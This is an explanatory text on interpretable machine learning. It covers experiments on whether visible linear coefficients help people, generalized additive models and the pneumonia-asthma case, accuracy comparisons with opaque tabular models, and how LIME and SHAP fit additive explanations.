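An expert can also notice when a visible coefficient looks odd. A doctor would probably question a model in which carbohydrates lower the risk of diabetes, or one Lipton mentions, in which asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. But this doesn't help when a wrong coefficient looks plausible. In the stroke example, unrecorded stress would make the coefficient for smoking too large, but it would still be positive, as everyone expects, so the doctor would see no reason in the table to question it.

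## What people can do with a visible linear model

A doctor can question an odd coefficient only if she notices it. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people notice odd coefficients, and whether seeing a model's coefficients helps people use the model.

### Apartment prices in New York

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Its predictions are in dollars, so nobody had to deal with the log-odds that confused people in Dervovic and colleagues' survey. The simpler of its two versions was

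price = −$260,000 + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The other version kept these numbers and added six more inputs, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding. The groups therefore saw the same predictions and differed only in how much they knew about how the model produced them.

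The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The researchers randomly assigned 252 of them to work without a model and the rest to these four groups:

| | Two inputs | Eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible | 248 people | 247 people |
| Coefficients hidden | 247 people | 256 people |

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, even if their model used only two. After practising on ten apartments, they went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the selling price themselves.

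The group that saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best. The group that saw eight did worst, behind even the groups that saw none. Eight inputs is within Miller's limit of about nine items, so that limit seems too high for sums with awkward numbers.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also expected people to follow the clear two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one, but they found no significant difference on the ten ordinary apartments. They had designed the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so it could have missed a smaller one. People who saw the two coefficients rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions. All four groups did better on average than people without a model, but they would have done better still by copying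 their model's predictions.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two-input model priced it at

−$260,000 + 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 = $1,516,000

An additive model adds the full $350,000 for every bathroom. The value of a third bathroom probably depends on the number of bedrooms, but both versions leave out that interaction. The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but they had good reason to consider the prediction too high. All four groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, and people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not.

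The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, while the two-input model predicted $1,190,000. The evidence here is less clear. Seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people's estimates differed from the model's prediction, but people who saw them made larger errors in estimating the price.

New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans, so in the second experiment the researchers divided them by ten and repeated the test with 750 new people. The main results were the same. In both experiments, the group with eight visible coefficients also made the largest errors in estimating ordinary prices. One possible reason is that the eight-input model gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient, because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest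 that people may have mistaken this for a fault.

### Why visible coefficients made errors harder to catch

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how much people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

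Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Nor did it change significantly when the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a human expert. This time, people who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the prices of the unusual apartments.

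There are two likely reasons for the change. People had already looked at each apartment by itself, so they were more likely to notice its odd layout. They also saw a different number when they made their final estimate. In the first two experiments, the screen for that estimate still showed each person's guess of the model's prediction. People with two visible coefficients guessed accurately, so the price on their screen was much too high for the apartment. People with a hidden model tended to guess lower than its actual prediction, apparently because they assumed that it would allow for the layout.

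The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations. All 800 participants used the two-input model, and none had to guess its predictions. Half saw the coefficients, and half of each group saw a warning that two apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These were the apartment from before and one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the warning, people who saw coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so the number left on the screen cannot fully explain this. With the warning, people corrected the prices more, and seeing coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

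Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, meaning that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. The warning's effect fits that explanation, but the experiment did not measure attention, and two coefficients and a subtraction are not much information. Seeing the arithmetic may instead have made the price more convincing, an effect that a warning could also weaken. Before the first experiment, the researchers had suggested something similar, that people may follow a model more if they understand how it reaches its predictions.

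### Bars, lines and curves

How well people can use a visible model depends on how it is drawn. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) compared three displays of models that predict house prices in Boston. The first showed a linear model with few inputs as a chart of its coefficients. The second showed a GAM as a grid of curves. The third showed a hybrid, with curves for a few inputs and a chart of coefficients for the rest.

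Participants studied one display for as long as they wanted, then drew what they remembered and matched inputs to their graphs. With the display in front of them again, they answered questions about how much the price would change if one input changed. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the study, only 398 passed a graph-reading test and continued, though the three groups in the paper add up to 381. Most of the public would probably do worse, because these participants were fairly good at reading graphs.

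People read the linear and hybrid displays faster than the GAM and remembered them more accurately. But they answered "what if" questions worst with the linear model and best with the GAM. This is surprising, because answering one with a linear model takes only one multiplication. With a curve, however, a reader can find the heights at the old and new values and subtract. One participant complained that the coefficients "relied on me doing a large portion of the math", and negative coefficients caused further confusion.

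This result depends partly on the type of chart used. A linear term can also be drawn as a sloping line, which would let people read off the answer in the same way. Abdul and colleagues chose bars to save space, and a test with 305 people then confirmed that bars were also quicker to read than straight-line graphs. Slack and colleagues' test with changed inputs showed that a linear model is not always bad for "what if" questions.

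Curves are harder to read when they have many bends. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading GAM curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The study used 144 plots based on 20 real datasets. The best predictor of the ratings was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

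Three types of GAM produced curves with 4, 6 and 50 kinks for the effect of the same input, and the formula gives these curves scores of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. A curve without kinks scores 1.7. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the second kink adds more effort than the twelfth.

The formula explains 86.4 percent of the variation in the plots' average ratings, but individual people's ratings vary more than the averages do. The plots also had no labels or context, and people judged their own effort. In a preliminary analysis, Kruschel and colleagues found that more people misread values on the plots the formula rated as harder, so the ratings probably reflect real difficulty. A modeller who wants people to read a GAM therefore has a reason to smooth its curves, as long as the kinks are not real features of the data.

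Some GAMs add another difficulty by including terms for interactions between pairs of inputs, which software usually draws as heatmaps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes drawing separate curves for different situations instead. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. The 8 am hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

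The researchers asked 25 people how the prediction changes with the hour. They answered 54 percent of the questions correctly with the curves and 34 percent with a curve and heatmaps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65 and 31 percent. The study was small and tested the researchers' own method. It also did not balance the order of the two displays or the datasets, so practice could explain some of the gap.

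### How data scientists read the plots

Professionals should be better able than the public to benefit from a visible model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine one of two about equally accurate models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six saw plots of a GAM, and five saw SHAP plots of a more opaque model, a boosted ensemble of trees.

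The researchers had planted faults in the data. They replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made predicted income spike at age 38. Only four of the 11 data scientists remarked on the spike, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One GAM user wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. Only one person noticed that three job categories were different names for federal employees.

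The GAM's plot correctly showed the spike at age 38. To find the fault, readers had to ask why being 38 would raise anyone's income, but most accepted the plot as the explanation.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same models. For a yes-or-no outcome like this one, the scores on the plots are contributions in log-odds. When asked to describe the plots' axes, at most 5.6 percent of respondents accurately explained what the score meant, and about half did not understand it at all. Even so, about two thirds rated the model as ready to use.

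Some participants saw charts altered so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and no less willing to use it. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and rated the model as less ready.

### An additive model or an explained opaque one

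The same survey compared people who read a GAM with people who read SHAP explanations of an opaque model. GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly, found the work less demanding and were more confident in their understanding. They were also more sceptical of the model than SHAP users when the charts were altered. This is evidence for additive models, but the two tools draw their plots differently, so the advantage may come from the plot design. A cleaner test would use the same design for both.

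*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) makes the comparison without human readers. It turns a set of explanations back into a model and measures how well that model predicts the outcome. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, a GAM with smooth curves had 0.900, and the model built from SHAP explanations had 0.895, so the explanations contained almost as much information useful for prediction as the GAM. But the rebuilt model is additive, so its score does not reflect any interactions the explanations describe. A computer can also use every number in an explanation, while many people in Kaur and colleagues' survey could not say what the numbers meant.

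People may also be reluctant to use an algorithm, and a visible model might make them more willing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) tested this with a model that shows its decision logic visually. The effect of transparency was smaller than expected and not significant. This fits the apartment experiments, in which people followed the clear model no more closely than the hidden one.

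### Who can use the coefficients

These experiments are strong evidence that showing people a model's coefficients does not by itself improve their decisions, but they do not show that coefficients are useless. People could easily simulate the two-input apartment model, which is valuable when they must apply a rule without a computer. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the model's two coefficients made initial estimates closer to its predictions, before they saw those predictions. They had apparently learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot.

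Visible coefficients also helped the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after seeing that $350,000 per bathroom would give absurd prices when there were more bathrooms than bedrooms. With a hidden model, they would have had to find this weakness by trying many apartments. An auditor can use the coefficients in a similar way, since she is looking for cases where the model fails and can take her time. She can also check whether a model used in court includes race as an input, though race may still affect the result through other inputs.

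Even professionals can miss faults in a model they have access to if they don't look for them, as happened with the data scientists who accepted the spike at age 38. *Gamut* (2019) studied how professional data scientists used an interactive tool for exploring GAMs. The participants had different reasons for interpreting models and often had to balance simplicity against completeness. Some asked to use the tool in their own work, which shows demand for such tools, but not that they help people find more errors.

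Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, hiding a model's details until someone requests them, and warning users about unusual cases. A developer who noticed the $350,000 coefficient could write such a warning for any apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Buyers could benefit from the warning without seeing the coefficient.

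## Curved additive models and the accuracy of opaque ones

In the apartment model, every bathroom adds $350,000, whether it is the first or the third. The loan model likewise subtracts 0.1 for each year in the job, although the first year probably tells a lender more than the thirtieth. A GAM replaces these straight lines with curves but keeps one term per input:

g(μ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

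The software estimates each curve f from the data. A generalized linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The curve for years in the job might fall steeply for two years and then level off. Each feature's contribution to an applicant's score is the height of its curve at her value minus its height at the baseline, and the contributions still add up exactly in any order. But no curve for bathrooms can make a third bathroom worth less in a one-bedroom apartment, because that is an interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms.

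### Fitting the curves

The first GAMs used splines for their curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the original fitting method, backfitting. It holds all the curves but one fixed, fits that curve to whatever the others leave unexplained, and then moves on to the next.

In 2012, Yin Lou and colleagues proposed building the curves from small decision trees that each use only one input. One tree might add 0.05 to the linear predictor if an applicant has been in her job for two years or less. The next tree, on the same input or another, corrects a little of the remaining error, and so on, in a process called gradient boosting. The trees that use years in the job add up to a single staircase-shaped function of that input. In ordinary boosted ensembles such as XGBoost, one tree can use several inputs, so the total contains interactions.

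Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) are the best-known software of this kind. Their staircases can follow sudden jumps that splines smooth over.

Neural additive models, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, give each input its own small neural network and add up the outputs. Training adjusts all the networks together. A network may have thousands of weights, but it takes in one number and returns one number, so a reader can plot it as a curve.

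A modeller can also add terms for pairs of inputs, which turns a GAM into a GA²M. Lou and colleagues' method first fits the best GAM it can, then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each would remove and keeps the top few. Once a model includes pairs, there is more than one way to divide its prediction among the inputs. The loan model with the extra term for missed payments and debt had the same problem.

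### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for these models comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the best predictions. Their AUC was 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and they led by about 0.02 on another.

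The project also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one rule it learned was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

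The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but they could not tell what else was wrong with the networks. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home too. The project therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one coefficient.

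Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on the records of 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. About 11 percent of the 14,199 patients had died. The model had 46 inputs and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. It too gave asthma a negative term. An editor can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The software centres every curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves their average linear predictor unchanged. Deciding how far to raise the redrawn term requires medical judgement, because the data contain little about asthmatics who went without intensive care.

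The curves also revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps also because these patients got care sooner. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk on the case, the old networks had probably also learned about chest pain, but the rule-based system had not, so there was no warning. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because 91 percent of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve in that range is not based on any data.

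Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. It needs editing only before doctors use it to choose treatment. An edited model would probably do slightly worse on the test patients, because the same pattern holds among them, so test accuracy alone would favour the model that is more dangerous for treatment decisions.

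Caruana and colleagues compared five models on these patients and on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosted ensemble) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

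The additive models matched or beat the opaque ones on both problems. The table doesn't include a neural network, but one with the lead of about 0.02 that neural networks had in the 1990s would roughly match the GA²M on pneumonia.

The curves seem to account for most of the GA²M's advantage over logistic regression. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges (age, for example, into ten groups). When the researchers gave the GA²M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, compared with its original lead of 0.014.

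For the second problem, the GA²M had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read through. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at one patient at a time and sorted the terms by how much each contributed to that patient's prediction. For one patient with a 93 percent predicted chance of returning to hospital, the largest contributions came from earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the previous year.

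### Does additivity cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than intelligible ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as loan records. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she writes that she has worked on many problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes one that needed an opaque model.

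Rudin also gives a theoretical argument. Many different models, called the Rashomon set, often fit the same data about equally well. If the set is large, she argues, it probably includes a model that people can understand. This is plausible but not guaranteed. For example, no additive model can predict whether two coins match better than chance, even if many neural networks solve the problem.

Credit data mostly support her. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and opaque ones with explanations in FICO's competition on explaining credit models. An additive model won one of the prizes. Dervovic and colleagues tested an additive risk model, a kind of GAM, on credit and bankruptcy data. Its AUC was about 0.011 below XGBoost's, which means it would wrongly rank about one more in every 90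 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. Lenders often require each input's effect to run in one direction only, and the estimated gap was zero when XGBoost was also constrained in this way.

The same tests include a much larger gap, 0.34, between XGBoost and a logistic regression. This gap is weak evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by using straight lines, because the logistic regression used unprocessed inputs and could not have negative coefficients. It could not have made use of an input that lowers the risk, such as years in the job.

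Broader studies have reached similar conclusions. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data. They describe the loss in performance from using a GAM as modest in many applications and found GAMs particularly competitive on smaller datasets.

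The largest current comparison is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks well. Researchers keep adding new models to the benchmark. It rates them as chess players are rated, by how often each beats the others. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected ten wins for every loss. These are some of the ratings from late October 2026, in Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*:

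| Model | Elo | Average gap to the best model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned | 949 | 35% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 18% |
| CatBoost (another boosted ensemble), tuned | 1,389 | 17% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 8% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 4% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) defines the last column as the percentage by which the best model's error on each dataset is lower than the listed model's, averaged over all the datasets.

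Replacing a linear model with an EBM closes about 70 percent of the Elo gap to XGBoost. XGBoost should still beat the EBM on about two datasets out of three. EBMs normally include some pairwise terms, so a GAM without them would probably do worse.

The pretrained models are far ahead of both. Developers train them on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables so that they can use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the remaining labels without further training. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that such models excelled on small datasets, while boosted trees were still strong contenders overall. Pretrained models have improved quickly since then. On a later leaderboard in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the pretrained model LimiX-2-1016 has a rating of 1,998. When Rudin made her argument, the most accurate opaque models were mainly ensembles and networks trained on one table at a time,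 so choosing an additive model now means giving up more accuracy, on average, than it did then.

These averages do not refute Rudin's claim, for two reasons. First, she allows for preprocessing, while TabArena tests models without further engineering of the inputs. This probably hurts linear models most, because they cannot represent a curve or an interaction unless someone adds it to the inputs.

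Second, the gap in accuracy between intelligible and opaque models varies widely between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1, for seven datasets. Logistic regression is 0.015 behind XGBoost on one of them and more than 0.6 behind on another. The type of outcome matters too. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, XGBoost beat a GAM on 12 of 14 datasets where the outcome was a quantity, but on only 5 of 10 where it was a category. Cheng and colleagues also give ratings from BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. Tuned linear models rate almost as high as tuned random forests when predicting categories (918 against 940), but far lower when predicting quantities (741 against 917).

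A percentage reduction in error can also sound more important than it is. Raising an AUC from 0.90 to 0.91 removes a tenth of the shortfall from a perfect score, but it may change few decisions. A hospital or a lender therefore has to measure on its own data how much it would lose by using an interpretable model. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing an opaque model be required to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were.

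### Images and text

A column in a loan table means the same thing in every row. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that such columns have no spatial or sequential structure for a model to exploit, so models that treat each input separately remain competitive on tables.

The pixel in row 40 and column 60 may be part of a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next. An additive model applies the same curve to that pixel's brightness in every photograph. If the dog moves slightly to the left, the model's terms change even though the animal is the same. Recognizing the ear requires detecting a pattern among neighbouring pixels wherever it appears, and that pattern is an interaction among many inputs.

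A word carries more meaning than a pixel, but its meaning depends on the words around it. "The film was good, not bad" and "the film was bad, not good" contain the same words, so a logistic regression with one coefficient per word gives both the same score. The model could have separate coefficients for "good" as the fourth word and "good" as the sixth, but then adding one word at the beginning would move every other word to a position with a different coefficient.

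Rudin thinks that interpretable models may match opaque ones on images as well. Her example is a neural network that learns typical parts of objects from the training images and classifies a new image by finding similar parts in it. The model sums over these larger parts, which a person can recognise, instead of over pixels, but a network still has to find them.

### Different curves with the same accuracy

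The pneumonia case depends on the model putting the effect of asthma in the asthma term. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why an additive model's curves may not be the only ones that fit.

In an additive model, adding 1 to every point on one curve and subtracting 1 from every point on another leaves all predictions unchanged. Caruana and colleagues removed this freedom by centring the curves. Even without centring, such a shift doesn't change the contributions, because the constant cancels out when we subtract the baseline.

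Correlated inputs are a harder problem. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome depends directly on three inputs, x₁, x₅ and x₆. But x₅ is just the square of another input, x₃, plus a little noise, so a curve for x₃ can do almost the same work. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on both sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Typical error (RMSE) on new data |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₅ and x₆ | 0.528 |
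| x₁, x₃ and x₆ | 0.539 |

The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs with different random starts. One model includes a curve for x₅ but leaves out x₃, while the other does the reverse, and a researcher without the formula could not safely choose between them. Correlated inputs cause the same problem in linear models, but curves make it worse because an input can replace any other that it resembles after a curved transformation.

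One remedy penalises curves whose outputs are correlated with each other, so that each input's effect stands apart. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an outcome that contains an interaction:

y = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Each has a slightly negative effect of its own, but the smaller of the two also raises the outcome. Strengthening the penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly, and a reader still could not tell what each input contributed by itself.

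Rudin expects a large Rashomon set to contain an intelligible model, but it may also contain several intelligible models with conflicting curves. In the pneumonia model, for example, part of asthma's apparent benefit could have ended up in the curve for wheezing, another of the 46 inputs. Deleting the asthma term would then leave some of the danger. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one. The conflict matters most to someone studying the disease, since anyone who only needs to know what a particular model will do can still read its curves exactly.

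### Between additive and opaque

Some newer models try to keep readable terms while allowing interactions. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, start with a linear model and let a neural network adjust each coefficient for each case:

η = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ × (1 + gⱼ(the other inputs))

They rescale every input to have an average of zero, and they force each correction g to be zero when all the other inputs are at their averages. So βⱼ is exactly the effect of input j for a case whose other inputs are all average. For other cases, the network can strengthen, weaken or reverse that effect.

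Xu and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the first term was 3x₁ × (1 + tanh(10x₂)), and the model recovered the coefficient of 3. But tanh(10x₂) rises so steeply that the number multiplying x₁ is about 5.9 when x₂ is 0.2 above its average and about 0.1 when x₂ is 0.2 below. The coefficient of 3, though correct for the average case, is therefore badly wrong for most others. They acknowledge that effects at the average can mislead in highly nonlinear models. They argue that their design avoids this by separating the linear part from the corrections, but their example suggests that a reader would need to see the corrections too.

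The locally additive models behind the bicycle-rental plots are a different compromise. The software first trains an opaque model to find which inputs interact. For each input with strong interactions, it then looks for conditions on the other inputs, such as whether it is a working day, that make that input's effect more uniform. It keeps the most useful conditions and fits one curve for each resulting situation.

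On the 24 datasets, these models never did worse than a GAM. They added about eight curves on average, and where XGBoost beat the GAM, they typically closed about a third of the gap. A GA²M was still more accurate on 11 of the datasets. Allowing more conditions per curve improves accuracy but gives a person more to read. On datasets where the outcome is a quantity, allowing three levels of conditions instead of two raised the typical share of the gap closed from 37 to 49 percent and roughly doubled the number of interactions.

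A curve does not always show the full effect of changing its variable, because the change can switch other variables to different curves. In the bicycle model, moving the hour from 6 to 7 am switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's own curve does not include. The plot marks this place with a dotted line and an arrow. The choice of conditions is also not completely stable. The researchers trained the model five times on each dataset, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. All five versions used the same conditions for 71 percent of the inputs, and for the rest, the curves a reader would see depended on which rows were left out.

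## LIME and SHAP as sums fitted to opaque models

A lender that uses an opaque model can still give each applicant a list of contributions by fitting a sum to the model's outputs for similar cases. This additive explanation assigns one number to each input, and the total matches or approximates the model's output for that applicant. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing such explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. An ensemble or a deep network is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so they explain its prediction with a simpler model, which is a weighted sum.

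### Fitting a linear model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which came before SHAP. LIME is designed to work with any classifier, and it needs only the classifier's outputs to do so.

Suppose a classifier decides that a message is about atheism. LIME represents the message as a list of its words, with a 1 for each word that is present. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from the presence or absence of a few words, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

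In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the opaque model, x is the original case, z is an altered copy and z′ is the copy's list of ones and zeros. D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω limits the explanation to K words by becoming infinite if g uses more. Solving this exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K words with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares. In simulated tests, Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per case and limited each explanation to ten words.

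The message classifier was 94 percent accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. A classifier that relies on it will do badly on text from other sources.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from seeing the predictions again. The classifier was a logistic regression, but its inputs came from inside an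 image-recognition network, so its coefficients were of no use to a reader, for the reason Lipton gives. LIME replaced them with a sum over visible patches of the image.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour does not fit this format. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible for the label. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear model may match it. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the sum fits. They consider LIME fairly robust to the random sampling of its copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

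In the loan model with the interaction, suppose each altered copy gives the woman either her own value or the reference applicant's for missed payments and for debt, which makes four combinations. LIME normally fits probabilities, but this example uses log-odds so that the logistic curve doesn't add interactions of its own. If each change away from her record halves the weight, the best-fitting sum gives 3.07 to missed payments and 0.57 to debt. These add up to 3.63, although the true gap is 3.5. With a much smaller σ, the numbers approach 3.2 and 0.7, the effects of changing each input alone from her record. With a very large σ, they approach 3.0 and 0.5. The lender's choice of σ therefore affects how much of the refusal the explanation attributes to debt.

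### Averaging over every order

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ is 1 if an input is present and 0 if it is missing, and each φ is the number the explanation gives to that input. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already connected several of these methods. The 2017 paper adds three requirements. The numbers must add up to the model's output for the case. A missing input must get zero. And if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of the others, its number must not fall. Only one set of numbers meets all three requirements, and it comes from a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a payoff among players:

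φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output, or its average output, when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when none or both of the others come first, and 1/6 for each case in which only one does. So a Shapley value is an input's average effect over all possible orders of revealing the inputs. In each order, the effects add up to the output minus the baseline, so the Shapley values do too.

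This is how the two orders in the loan model gave 3.0 for missed payments and 0.5 for debt. With 20 inputs, the formula needs the model's output for about a million sets. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of sets by running a weighted regression like LIME's, but with these weights:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where k is the number of inputs present and C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when all the inputs are present or none are, which forces the sum to match the model exactly in both cases. Here are both fits for the loan example:

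| Missed payments | Debt ratio | Loan model | LIME fit | SHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 1.9 | 1.86 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.2 | 1.29 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 40% | −1.3 | −1.21 | −1.1 |
| 0 | 30% | −1.6 | −1.78 | −1.6 |

No sum can match the model on all four rows. SHAP's sum is exact for the woman and the reference applicant but off by 0.2 on the two rows in between. LIME's sum has a small error on every row.

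A reader also cannot tell from the numbers 3.0 and 0.5 that the inputs interact, because a model that added 1.5 per missed payment and 0.5 per unit of debt would get the same explanation. But cutting the woman's debt ratio by ten percentage points would lower her linear predictor by 0.7 in the real model and by 0.5 in the additive one.

### SHAP on a linear model

In a linear model, revealing an input replaces its average value with its actual one. This changes the output by the coefficient times the difference, whatever else is known, so every order gives the same answer:

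φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

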